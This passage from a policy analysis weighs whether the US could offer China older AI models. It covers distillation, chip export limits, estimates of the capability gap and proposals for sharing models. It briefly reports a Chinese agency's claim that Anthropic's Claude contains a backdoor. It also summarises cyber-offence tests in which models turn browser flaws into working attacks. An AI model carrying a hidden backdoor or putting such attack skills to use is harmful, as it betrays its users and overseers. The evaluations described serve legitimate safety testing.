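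Researchers linked to the Chinese military also used Llama. The Japan Times (2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the army's leading research body. They built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions, from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. They trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that such terms are hard to enforce.

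Llama 2 was already an older model when the paper appeared, because Meta had released Llama 3 in April. GZERO Media notes that Meta had reached Llama 3.2 by the time the press reported on ChatBIT in November. So military researchers were willing to use a previous-generation American model, and they needed very little data to adapt it. That doesn't mean it helped the Chinese army much, because the paper described a research project, and a model that small made many mistakes whatever its users trained it on.

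Chinese companies kept making their own models even though Llama was free. Alibaba continued to develop its Qwen family, and DeepSeek trained V3. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used ratings by people who compared answers without knowing which model had written them. By those ratings, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models.

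The table compares the two main families. A derivative is a model that someone has made by adapting another.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads, March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |

Llama's share of new derivative models peaked at 44% in August 2024. The analyst firm theCUBE Research cites reports of more than 151,000 Qwen derivatives in 2026, 4.7 times as many as for Llama.

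These counts are rough because automated systems download the same small models repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people. Which model family leads also depends on model size. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It found 207 based on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and 55 based on a Llama model of the same size. At 7 or 8 billion weights, Llama led by 287 to 33.

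The download figures also cover the whole world. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* offers better evidence about China, though only for scientists. It looked at 2026 research papers that relied on a single family of models. After adjusting for other differences, it estimated that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. Another 15.0% of the Chinese papers used an open-weight model from elsewhere. Nearly half used closed models, many of them presumably American. Chinese scientists used foreign models even when free Chinese ones were available, much as Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips.

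Llama probably helped Chinese developers most in 2023 and early 2024, when it gave them a proven design and a good model to compare with their own. This help is hard to separate from that of published research and other companies' open models. Chinese developers did much of the later work themselves, and they took the lead more easily because Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users.

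### Whether OpenAI's open models changed Chinese choices

OpenAI's August 2025 release was closer to a deliberate offer of an older model. Its two open models performed at or near the level of o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had been selling since April, but they handled only text. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped that the world would build on American open models, and the company promoted them to countries that wanted more control over their AI.

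OpenAI's open models seem to have made little difference in China. Gordon reports in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* that Chinese companies had rushed to put Chinese models into social media, cars and even air conditioners since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. To win them over, OpenAI would have needed to offer something clearly better than what they already had. Chinese developers also kept releasing new models in the following months.

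Elsewhere, the larger OpenAI model was popular for its size. Lambert and Brand found that its adoption was roughly 17 to 20 times their target for comparable models. Yet OpenAI's open models appeared in only 0.7% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, compared with 22.0% for Qwen. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggests that the United States could again have the smartest open models while far fewer people use them. The figures don't separate out Chinese companies, so some may use OpenAI's models quietly.

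Neither release gave Chinese companies much assurance that more would follow. OpenAI would not commit to a schedule for further open models, and Meta was reconsidering its approach to them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a conference in July 2025 that companies with the best models can sell access at a premium and have little reason to give them to competitors. Companies that are behind gain more from giving models away, because doing so shows how advanced they are and wins goodwill. If Toner is right, a rival cannot rely on the leading American companies to keep publishing good models unless the US government pays or requires them to.

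### The November 2026 delays

In late 2026 Chinese developers began to lose two kinds of access to American technology. American AI companies were getting better at blocking distillation, and the US government was restricting the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Reports of the effects give a rough idea of what that access was worth.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. One person cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times blamed this partly on safeguards against distillation. Moonshot had similar trouble with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and started distilling Google's and Meta's instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that losing distillation completely could increase their lag behind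 the best American models to nine months, from roughly three to six, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

Losing foreign data centres could do even more harm. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of them, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about the middle of 2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the previous flagship, Kimi K3. The November rule on foreign data centres applies once a centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that were about as fast as H100s, so the same training would have taken roughly 2.7 times as long on 750.

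The rule probably did not cause the delay to GLM-5.5. The Business Times reported that it took effect on 19 November, and Inquisitr reported that it would not apply for 90 days. Either way, it came too late to explain why a model due that month was behind schedule. Anonymous insiders forecast longer delays from the rule, but they may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own engineers, and developers of large models often miss deadlines for ordinary reasons.

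Even so, Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that they found access valuable. Anthropic says it intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. In a joint advisory in September 2026, America's NSA, CISA and FBI concluded that distillation made Chinese development significantly faster and cheaper. If DeepSeek's researchers are right, distillation is worth three to six months.

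An older model would probably be worth less to distill, because the developers were copying some of the best models available. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable itself, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. But Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests that it could still learn from models that were not its first choice. An owner that offered a rival an older model through an API would have to keep monitoring for distillation. If it handed over the weights, it could not tell whether the rival was distilling the model.

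API access to an older model would also give the rival computing power, because the owner's chips produce every answer. For Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips, this might be as valuable as the model itself. API access could therefore partly undermine the chip controls unless the owner capped how much these companies could use. Sharing the weights would not have this effect, because Chinese companies would have to run the model on their own scarce chips.

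Chinese companies are already looking for replacements. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is now trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Cutting off access may slow these companies' next models while giving China's chip industry new customers. Offering American access again could win back some of that business, but after 2026 Chinese companies would have good reason to keep their Chinese suppliers as well.

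## How far behind would the offered AI model have to be?

If Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by seven months, an American model released eight months ago is no help to China. The seller therefore has to choose between a seller-based limit, which keeps the permitted product a fixed distance behind the seller's best, and a buyer-based limit, which sets it at or slightly above what the buyer can make. American officials and legislators have tried or proposed both for chip technology.

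### Two generations behind

By 2001, American officials were using export licences to try to keep China's chip factories at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best in the world. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the results. Chipmakers counted each reduction in feature size, the size of a chip's components, as a new generation, such as the step from 0.35 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

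| Year | Feature size in China (microns) | Feature size in the United States (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

China was two generations behind in 1999 but only one by early 2002. The gap had been seven to ten years in 1986 and had shrunk to two years or less. The Defense Department doubted that China had come so far, but it relied partly on a study using 1997 data, while GAO's staff had visited the factories.

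The limit failed mainly because China could buy from other countries. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that shares information about sensitive exports, but it was the only member worried about China buying chipmaking machines. In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let the American company Emcore sell a machine to a Chinese institute, which later bought a similar one from Germany. In 2001 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC got tired of waiting for an American licence and bought a Swedish machine instead. The Commerce Department then approved the sale of a more advanced American one.

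American officials did not apply the limit very strictly either. Between 1997 and 2000 they denied licences for only 0.4%, by value, of the chipmaking equipment that companies applied to sell to China. Licences usually specified how small the features on the buyer's chips could be, but no American official had checked a chipmaking machine in China for five years.

Nobody had written the limit down. A senior Commerce official described it to GAO in March 2001 and confirmed it after leaving office. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments then denied that it was their policy, although Commerce's own comments acknowledged that it kept some exports two generations behind. The government had not completed a study of what China could buy elsewhere since 1987, so officials were enforcing a gap without knowing whether it still existed. A 2008 GAO follow-up found China still one generation behind.

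China could get better chipmaking machines from Germany and Sweden, so the American limit did not hold it back. An AI offer that ignored the buyer's alternatives would fail in a different way. Chinese companies make their own AI models, so nobody there would use an American model old enough to be worse than theirs.

### Sullivan's objection

Three weeks before the first controls on AI chips, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told a technology summit that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States should seek the largest possible lead because of the "foundational nature" of advanced logic and memory chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce official, called the speech "a transformational document".

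The controls that followed set an absolute limit on chip speed. Under a fixed limit, the chips a buyer can import stay the same while the seller's best chips improve, so the gap between them grows every year. But the buyer's own chips also improve, and the limit has little effect once they exceed it. By 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C had far more computing power than the H20.

Sullivan called the old approach, in which the limit rose with American progress, a "sliding scale". Rhodium Group uses the same phrase for a buyer-based limit, a policy of selling better chips as Chinese ones improve.

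### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

In an August 2025 letter to Howard Lutnick, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed limiting chip exports based on what China could make itself (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Lutnick had just defended the H20 as America's fourth-best chip. Moolenaar argued that, whatever its rank among American chips, the H20 would help Chinese developers compete with American ones if it was even moderately better than China's own chips.

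He instead proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chips China could produce in commercial quantities. Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese chips every year, and the Commerce Department would then set limits on total processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

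Moolenaar did not define "marginal", and a chip can be worse than China's best on one measure and better on another. The H20 had less computing power than the Ascend 910C but faster memory. The H200, which the United States cleared for sale four months later, has about a third more computing power than the 910C by outside estimates. An official who wanted to approve the H200 could perhaps have called that difference marginal.

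The letter also proposed capping China's total computing power, from both domestic and imported chips, at 10% of America's. Moolenaar expected Huawei to make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies deployed about 14 million. If every chip counted equally and the cap applied to each year's additions, China could add 1.4 million chips, of which 1.2 million could be American. A real calculation would have to weight each chip by its computing power, and would probably allow fewer imports of chips as good as Nvidia's.

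The result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of Chinese output. Rhodium Group reports that others put Huawei's 2025 production at 700,000 chips or more, including what it obtained from TSMC. That estimate would leave room for only 700,000 American chips. If Chinese factories alone exceeded the 10% limit, the United States would miss its target even if it refused every sale.

Moolenaar wanted to apply the same quality limit to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. The cloud companies would verify customers' identities, record their work and stop them from training frontier models. An AI developer could put similar conditions on API access to an older model.

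### Rewarding the buyer's progress

A month before Moolenaar wrote his letter, Rhodium Group argued against loosening export limits whenever Chinese chips improve. Under such a policy, supporting Huawei would give China better domestic chips and also force the United States to sell it better American ones. Chinese officials would therefore have more reason to fund domestic chipmakers.

This problem is specific to buyer-based limits. Suppose a rival's best AI model is seven months behind the American frontier, and the United States offers it a model that is always five months behind. If the rival's researchers narrow their own lag to six months, the best model available to the rival is still the American one, so their work gives the rival only some protection against a cut-off.

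Now suppose the United States promises a model two months better than the rival's own. The rival again starts with access to a model five months behind the frontier. But when its researchers cut their own lag from seven months to six, the offered model's lag falls to four, so the rival gets the full benefit of their work. Gallini's argument about licensing depends on the seller's product replacing some of what the buyer could gain from research, which a buyer-based offer does not do.

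This objection is sound, but it may not matter much for China. Beijing was already paying for domestic chips when the American limit did not change with Chinese progress and so gave it no prospect of better imports. It wants its own AI models for security reasons too, so a slightly larger reward for research would probably change its spending little. Moolenaar's cap would also reduce the reward, because better and more plentiful Chinese chips would use up more of the 10% and leave less room for imports.

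A seller-based offer discourages research only while the offered product is ahead of the buyer's own. If the rival in the example narrowed its lag to five months, the American model would be worth nothing to it, and it would get the full benefit of further research.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the design of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model completes the task is:

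p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted its results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI then looked for when American models had reached V4's ability. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

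On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of completing a task, so GPT-5.5 should complete about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of completing.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. V4 scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained V4 on the unpublished tests.

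The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

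Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones for 2026, which is a rough guide to China's position because the best Chinese models are mostly open. The open models were four months behind on average, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The lag was probably shorter than that because American models improved unusually fast in early 2026. If so, the lag measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays just as large.

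Estimates of the gap began to diverge after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had found that the previous leading Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model six months older in overall ability and one four months older in cybersecurity. But K3 beat the top American models in tests of web-page design, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

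Others thought K3 was still several months behind. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured its lag with two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on a provisional score that scaling01 calculated from early results. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind.

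K3 did worst in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control using 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

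The two institutes did not express these results as a lag in months. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

These estimates put China roughly four to eight months behind in mid-2026, with almost no lag in a few kinds of programming. The gap may have begun to widen since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

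### What the estimates miss

Some widely reported figures measure the gap in test scores rather than in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. The size of a gap in scores depends on how hard the test is. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points in competition mathematics and by 34 on PortBench. When both models score close to 100%, a test can't distinguish them, even if one is much more capable.

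Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. That result was good evidence that K3 could write software about as well as leading American models, but weak evidence that it was better overall.

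Comparing only publicly available models understates the American lead because it leaves out unreleased ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got the similarly capable Fable 5 on 9 June. For those three and a half months, a comparison of public models would have missed a large part of Anthropic's progress. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but they have had less reason to, since most publish their best models to attract users.

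A model sold as "five months old" may be more than five months behind its developer's best internal model. If the developer usually finishes a model three and a half months before releasing it, a model released five months ago trails the best internal one by about eight and a half months.

The usual estimates also compare the rival's models with the seller's earlier ones, which is the right way to tell whether an older model would improve on what the rival has now. But a seller also needs to know how long the rival will take to match the seller's current best model. scaling01 fitted trends to Epoch's index and projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That is about twice K3's measured lag, though a forecast from so few models could easily be wrong.

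Benchmarks measure what a single copy of a model can do with ample computing power. In the simulated network attack, for example, K3 could process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its 2.8 trillion weights alone, at 8 bits each, would fill the memory of about 20 H200s. A country that can run such a model for a few thousand engineers is further behind than one that can run it for millions, even if their models score the same.

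An older American model might therefore be worth having even if it was no more capable than the rival's own. It might need fewer chips, or the seller might run it on its own chips and offer access through an API. But Chinese models are often cheap to run. CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. If the seller offered only the weights, a rival short of chips might prefer its own model.

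### What an offer is worth

Without these complications, the value of an offer in months is the rival's lag minus the age of the offered model. If the rival is seven months behind and the model is five months old, the offer is worth two months. If the model is eight months old, the rival already has something better, so the offer is worth nothing.

| Rival's lag | Offered model 3 months old | 5 months old | 8 months old |
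|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 months | 4 months | 2 months | Nothing |
| 9 months | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |

The two sides could easily disagree about which row they were in. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was two months behind, so a five-month-old American model would have been worthless to China. By CAISI's tests, V4 was eight months behind, so the same model would have been three months ahead of it. A buyer-based limit would not avoid the dispute. If the United States promised a model two months better than V4, China would be entitled to the newest American model by DeepSeek's figures, but to a six-month-old one by CAISI's.

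Even honest measurements are too imprecise to detect such small differences reliably. At 14 points a year, two months of progress is about 2.3 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch could only place DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, between 141.0 and 147.2, a range that covers more than five months of progress. An official who tried to offer a model two months ahead of the rival's might offer one that was behind it, or much further ahead than intended.

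A limit set in generations also depends on how often the developer releases models. If it releases a new model every six months and always offers the previous one, the offered model is six months old just after a release and 12 months old just before the next. The table below assumes that the rival stays seven months behind.

| Time between releases | Age of the previous model | Value just after a release | Value just before the next |
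|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6–12 months | 1 month | Nothing |
| 4 months | 4–8 months | 3 months | Nothing |
| 2 months | 2–4 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Under a "one generation behind" rule, the offer would be worthless to the rival for five months out of every six if releases came six months apart. If they came two months apart, the rival would always be offered a model much better than its own, and the seller would have given up most of its lead without changing the wording of the rule. Real releases are less regular. Opus 4.8 was only 12 days old when Fable 5 replaced it as Anthropic's best public model, so "one generation behind" would then have meant 12 days behind. A limit in months is safer for the seller if the agreement specifies whether the months run from a model's completion or from its release.

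If the rival is catching up, even a limit set in months eventually stops working. Suppose the rival starts seven months behind and closes the gap by a quarter of a month every month. A five-month-old model would at first move it forward by two months, but after eight months the same offer would give it no gain. To keep the rival interested, the United States would have to offer ever newer models. If the gap instead grew to the nine months in Ahmed's warning, a five-month-old model would move the rival forward by four months, and the United States might decide it was giving too much away.

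A deal is possible only if the rival is far enough behind that the seller can offer an improvement the rival would accept and still keep the lead it insists on. If the United States wanted to stay six months ahead of a rival seven months behind, it could offer a model at most one month ahead of the rival's own. If the rival were only four or five months behind, any model old enough for the United States to share would be worse than what the rival already had.

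Chips could be much further behind than AI models and still be useful to a rival. The United States could sell H200s that were about 18 months behind its best chips, and Chinese developers still wanted them. By every estimate here, an AI model that old would be useless to them.

### Limits on models proposed in 2026

In July 2026 The Washington Post reported an American idea to cap open-weight releases at the level of Chinese open models. This would be a buyer-based limit with no margin. American companies could publish models as capable as those anyone could already download from China. That would help the companies compete for users in other countries, but China would gain almost nothing from the models.

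Such a cap would let Chinese developers decide what American ones could publish. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights on 27 July, which would have immediately raised the permitted level. Officials would also have had to decide how to measure ability. K3 was close to the American frontier in programming and far below it in hacking, so a cap on overall ability might have allowed the release of an American model much better at attacking computers than any published Chinese model.

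China's own proposal is meant to protect Chinese models. A draft from October 2026 would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights or world-leading abilities, but would exempt API access. K3 is well above the size limit. A smaller model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which is well below the limit, could still be restricted if its abilities were world-leading. The abilities condition works like a seller-based limit, because what counts as world-leading rises as the best models improve.

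The exemption for API access would let Chinese companies continue selling their best models abroad without giving up control of the weights. If the draft took effect in this form, Chinese developers would stop publishing their strongest models, and Chinese open models would improve more slowly. Under the American idea of a cap, American companies would then have to hold back their own open releases even as the best models in both countries improved.

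## Could older AI models buy agreement from a rival?

A settlement on AI would probably require China to limit its own programme or accept an American lead. China hopes its own models will bring economic benefit, security against a decisive American military lead, status, and independence from foreign suppliers. An older American model could help persuade China to settle only if it provided some of these. It could bring economic benefit, but it would do little for China's security and might damage its status and independence.

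### What an older model would supply

Hospitals, banks and factories can get a lot from a model that is a few months behind the best, but many Chinese users already have something newer. China has approved no American models, and American companies officially bar Chinese users. Even so, MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers and company experts reach American models through intermediaries abroad, a practice the authorities have tolerated. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found Chinese organisations distilling leading American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

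As long as this continues, an official offer of older models would be worse than what many Chinese developers already get without giving anything up. If American companies block their access, the offer will become more attractive.

Sharing an older model would leave in place the military gap that China fears, because China worries most about the newest American models. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing promotes open AI to the world but privately fears Mythos, a closed model it cannot access. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

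Access to an older model could help China defend itself a little. The makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and Chinese engineers could use an older model to repair some of their own software. But a newer model would find flaws that the older one had missed, and finding flaws is also the use an American seller would be most likely to block.

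The offer could also hurt China's pride. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he feared that a tiny minority would have the most advanced AI while everyone else made do with "feeble AI". Liu wants the best models to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make that happen. His post is not government policy, but senior officials reportedly took offence when Lutnick called the H20 America's fourth-best chip. An official offer of last year's model would invite the same reaction.

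Even America's friends worry about depending on its AI models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without frontier models must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that imports American models could lose access, receive a worse service or have its data stolen, while one that refuses them could fall behind economically and militarily. China can avoid much of this dilemma because it has good models of its own, so it would give up more independence than most countries if it let those models lapse and relied on an American service.

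### Who would share with a rival

Much of the writing on sharing AI's benefits concerns allies or poorer countries. Clare, Manning and Dennis write mostly about poorer countries. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would exclude both the United States and China. The table lists their proposal alongside others for sharing models or other benefits.

| Proposal | Who would benefit | What they would get |
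|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | China, in a hypothetical crisis | Inspections of American development, and perhaps the previous generation of models |
| Stafford and Trager | The state that is behind | Other discoveries, if it gives up one technology |
| Amodei | A growing coalition, and eventually its adversaries | AI's benefits, if the adversaries stop competing |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Allied states | The frontier model, through an API or a licensed local body |
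| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies | Frontier models that the members build together |
| MacCarthy | The United States and China | Use of each other's models, if they pass shared safety tests |

None of these writers defends a standing offer to share the previous generation of models with a rival. Scher and Thiergart come closest, but they only describe such a bargain, and they pair the models with inspections.

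An offer of older models would work best when combined with inspections. The inspections would address China's fear of a sudden American breakthrough, and the models would give it a share of the economic gains during the slowdown. The United States would give up little by sharing them, and China would lose something valuable if the agreement collapsed. Without inspections, China would receive a useful product but would have no more reason than before to believe it was safe from such a breakthrough.

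The economic benefit is also limited. Abecassis and colleagues point out that using models behind the frontier puts a country's whole economy at a disadvantage, because every business that relies on them is less efficient than its foreign competitors. Meanwhile, the leader earns more and can spend the money on extending its lead.

### Anthropic's case for a wide lead

Anthropic wants tighter limits on Chinese access to chips and models. It argued in a May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. Anthropic starts from computing power, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close by getting round American restrictions and by using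 American models in their own research. Officially offering them models would give them some of the same help legally.

Anthropic also thinks a close race is dangerous. Companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide lead would give democracies time to set the rules and the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Anthropic supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts, but expects them to be most productive when the United States is far ahead.

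Anthropic would profit from these policies because Chinese models compete with its own, often at much lower prices, and because the paper also recommends that the government promote American AI abroad. Chinese state media have cited this commercial motive in attacking both the paper, in Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), and a later essay by Amodei, in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). These outlets also have a stake in the argument. Anthropic has turned away some business too, since it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

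The predicted lead of 12 to 24 months is the most doubtful part of the case. DeepSeek's researchers thought that losing distillation completely could leave them about nine months behind, so tighter chip controls would have to produce the rest of the lead. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres will be an early test of whether such controls can do that.

Anthropic's plan also assumes that China would become more cooperative as it fell further behind. The paper calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but in Scher and Thiergart's scenario, a similar advantage leads China to threaten war. China's response depends largely on whether its leaders think they could catch up. If they expect AI models to build ever better successors, they may conclude that they could never close an 18-month gap and should act before it opens.

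A wide lead would, however, give the United States more to offer. If China were 18 months behind, the United States could share a nine-month-old model that was far better than China's own and still keep a nine-month lead. The restrictions that Anthropic recommends could therefore make sharing a more useful reward later.

### Chinese views of American models

China's government publicly plays down any need for American models but in effect defends the right of Chinese companies to learn from them. On 9 September 2026, after American agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The same day, the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common way for models to learn from one another and accused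 Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Chinese authorities have also begun to discourage the use of some American models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. MacCarthy adds that the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance. Beijing had treated the H20 chip in much the same way.

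In August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster set out conditions for AI talks that asked for equal treatment rather than access. Bloomberg reports that the account wanted proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and wanted the two sides to agree on how real security threats differ from ordinary competition.

Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a detailed agenda that includes preventing cyberattacks and biological misuse, comparing ways of testing models, and naming emergency contacts. It does not include access to models, but Xiao does suggest that both governments avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before they meet. On this evidence, Beijing would probably value an end to some American restrictions more than a gift of American models.

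China's public statements may hide some of what it wants, since admitting a need for American models would weaken its negotiating position. Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that an offer of older American models would attract many users, but it would be less likely to make the companies stop their own work. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge" but dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

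### Terms that might change the answer

The United States could promise to keep the service running for a fixed period, such as five years. This would reduce the risk of a cut-off and let Chinese companies build products on the American model. But Washington would give up its main means of pressure, and would have to keep serving China even during a crisis over Taiwan.

China would find such a promise hard to believe. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive first raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials on a Thursday in June. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users the next day. An administration that acted this fast against allies would not hesitate to cut off a rival, and a later president could cancel any promise this one made.

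A neutral country could make the guarantee more credible by holding a copy of the weights and releasing it to China if the service stopped. Washington would then have to accept that cutting China off meant permanently losing control of the model. It would also have to trust the neutral country to protect the weights from theft.

The United States could instead promise a maximum lag, so that China always had a model no more than, say, six months behind America's best. China could then stop worrying that the United States would let the offered model become outdated, but the same lag would leave it further behind if progress sped up. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag amounts to seven points. If progress became three times as fast, it would amount to 21. A limit measured in months would therefore protect China least in the situation it fears most, when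 AI is rapidly improving itself.

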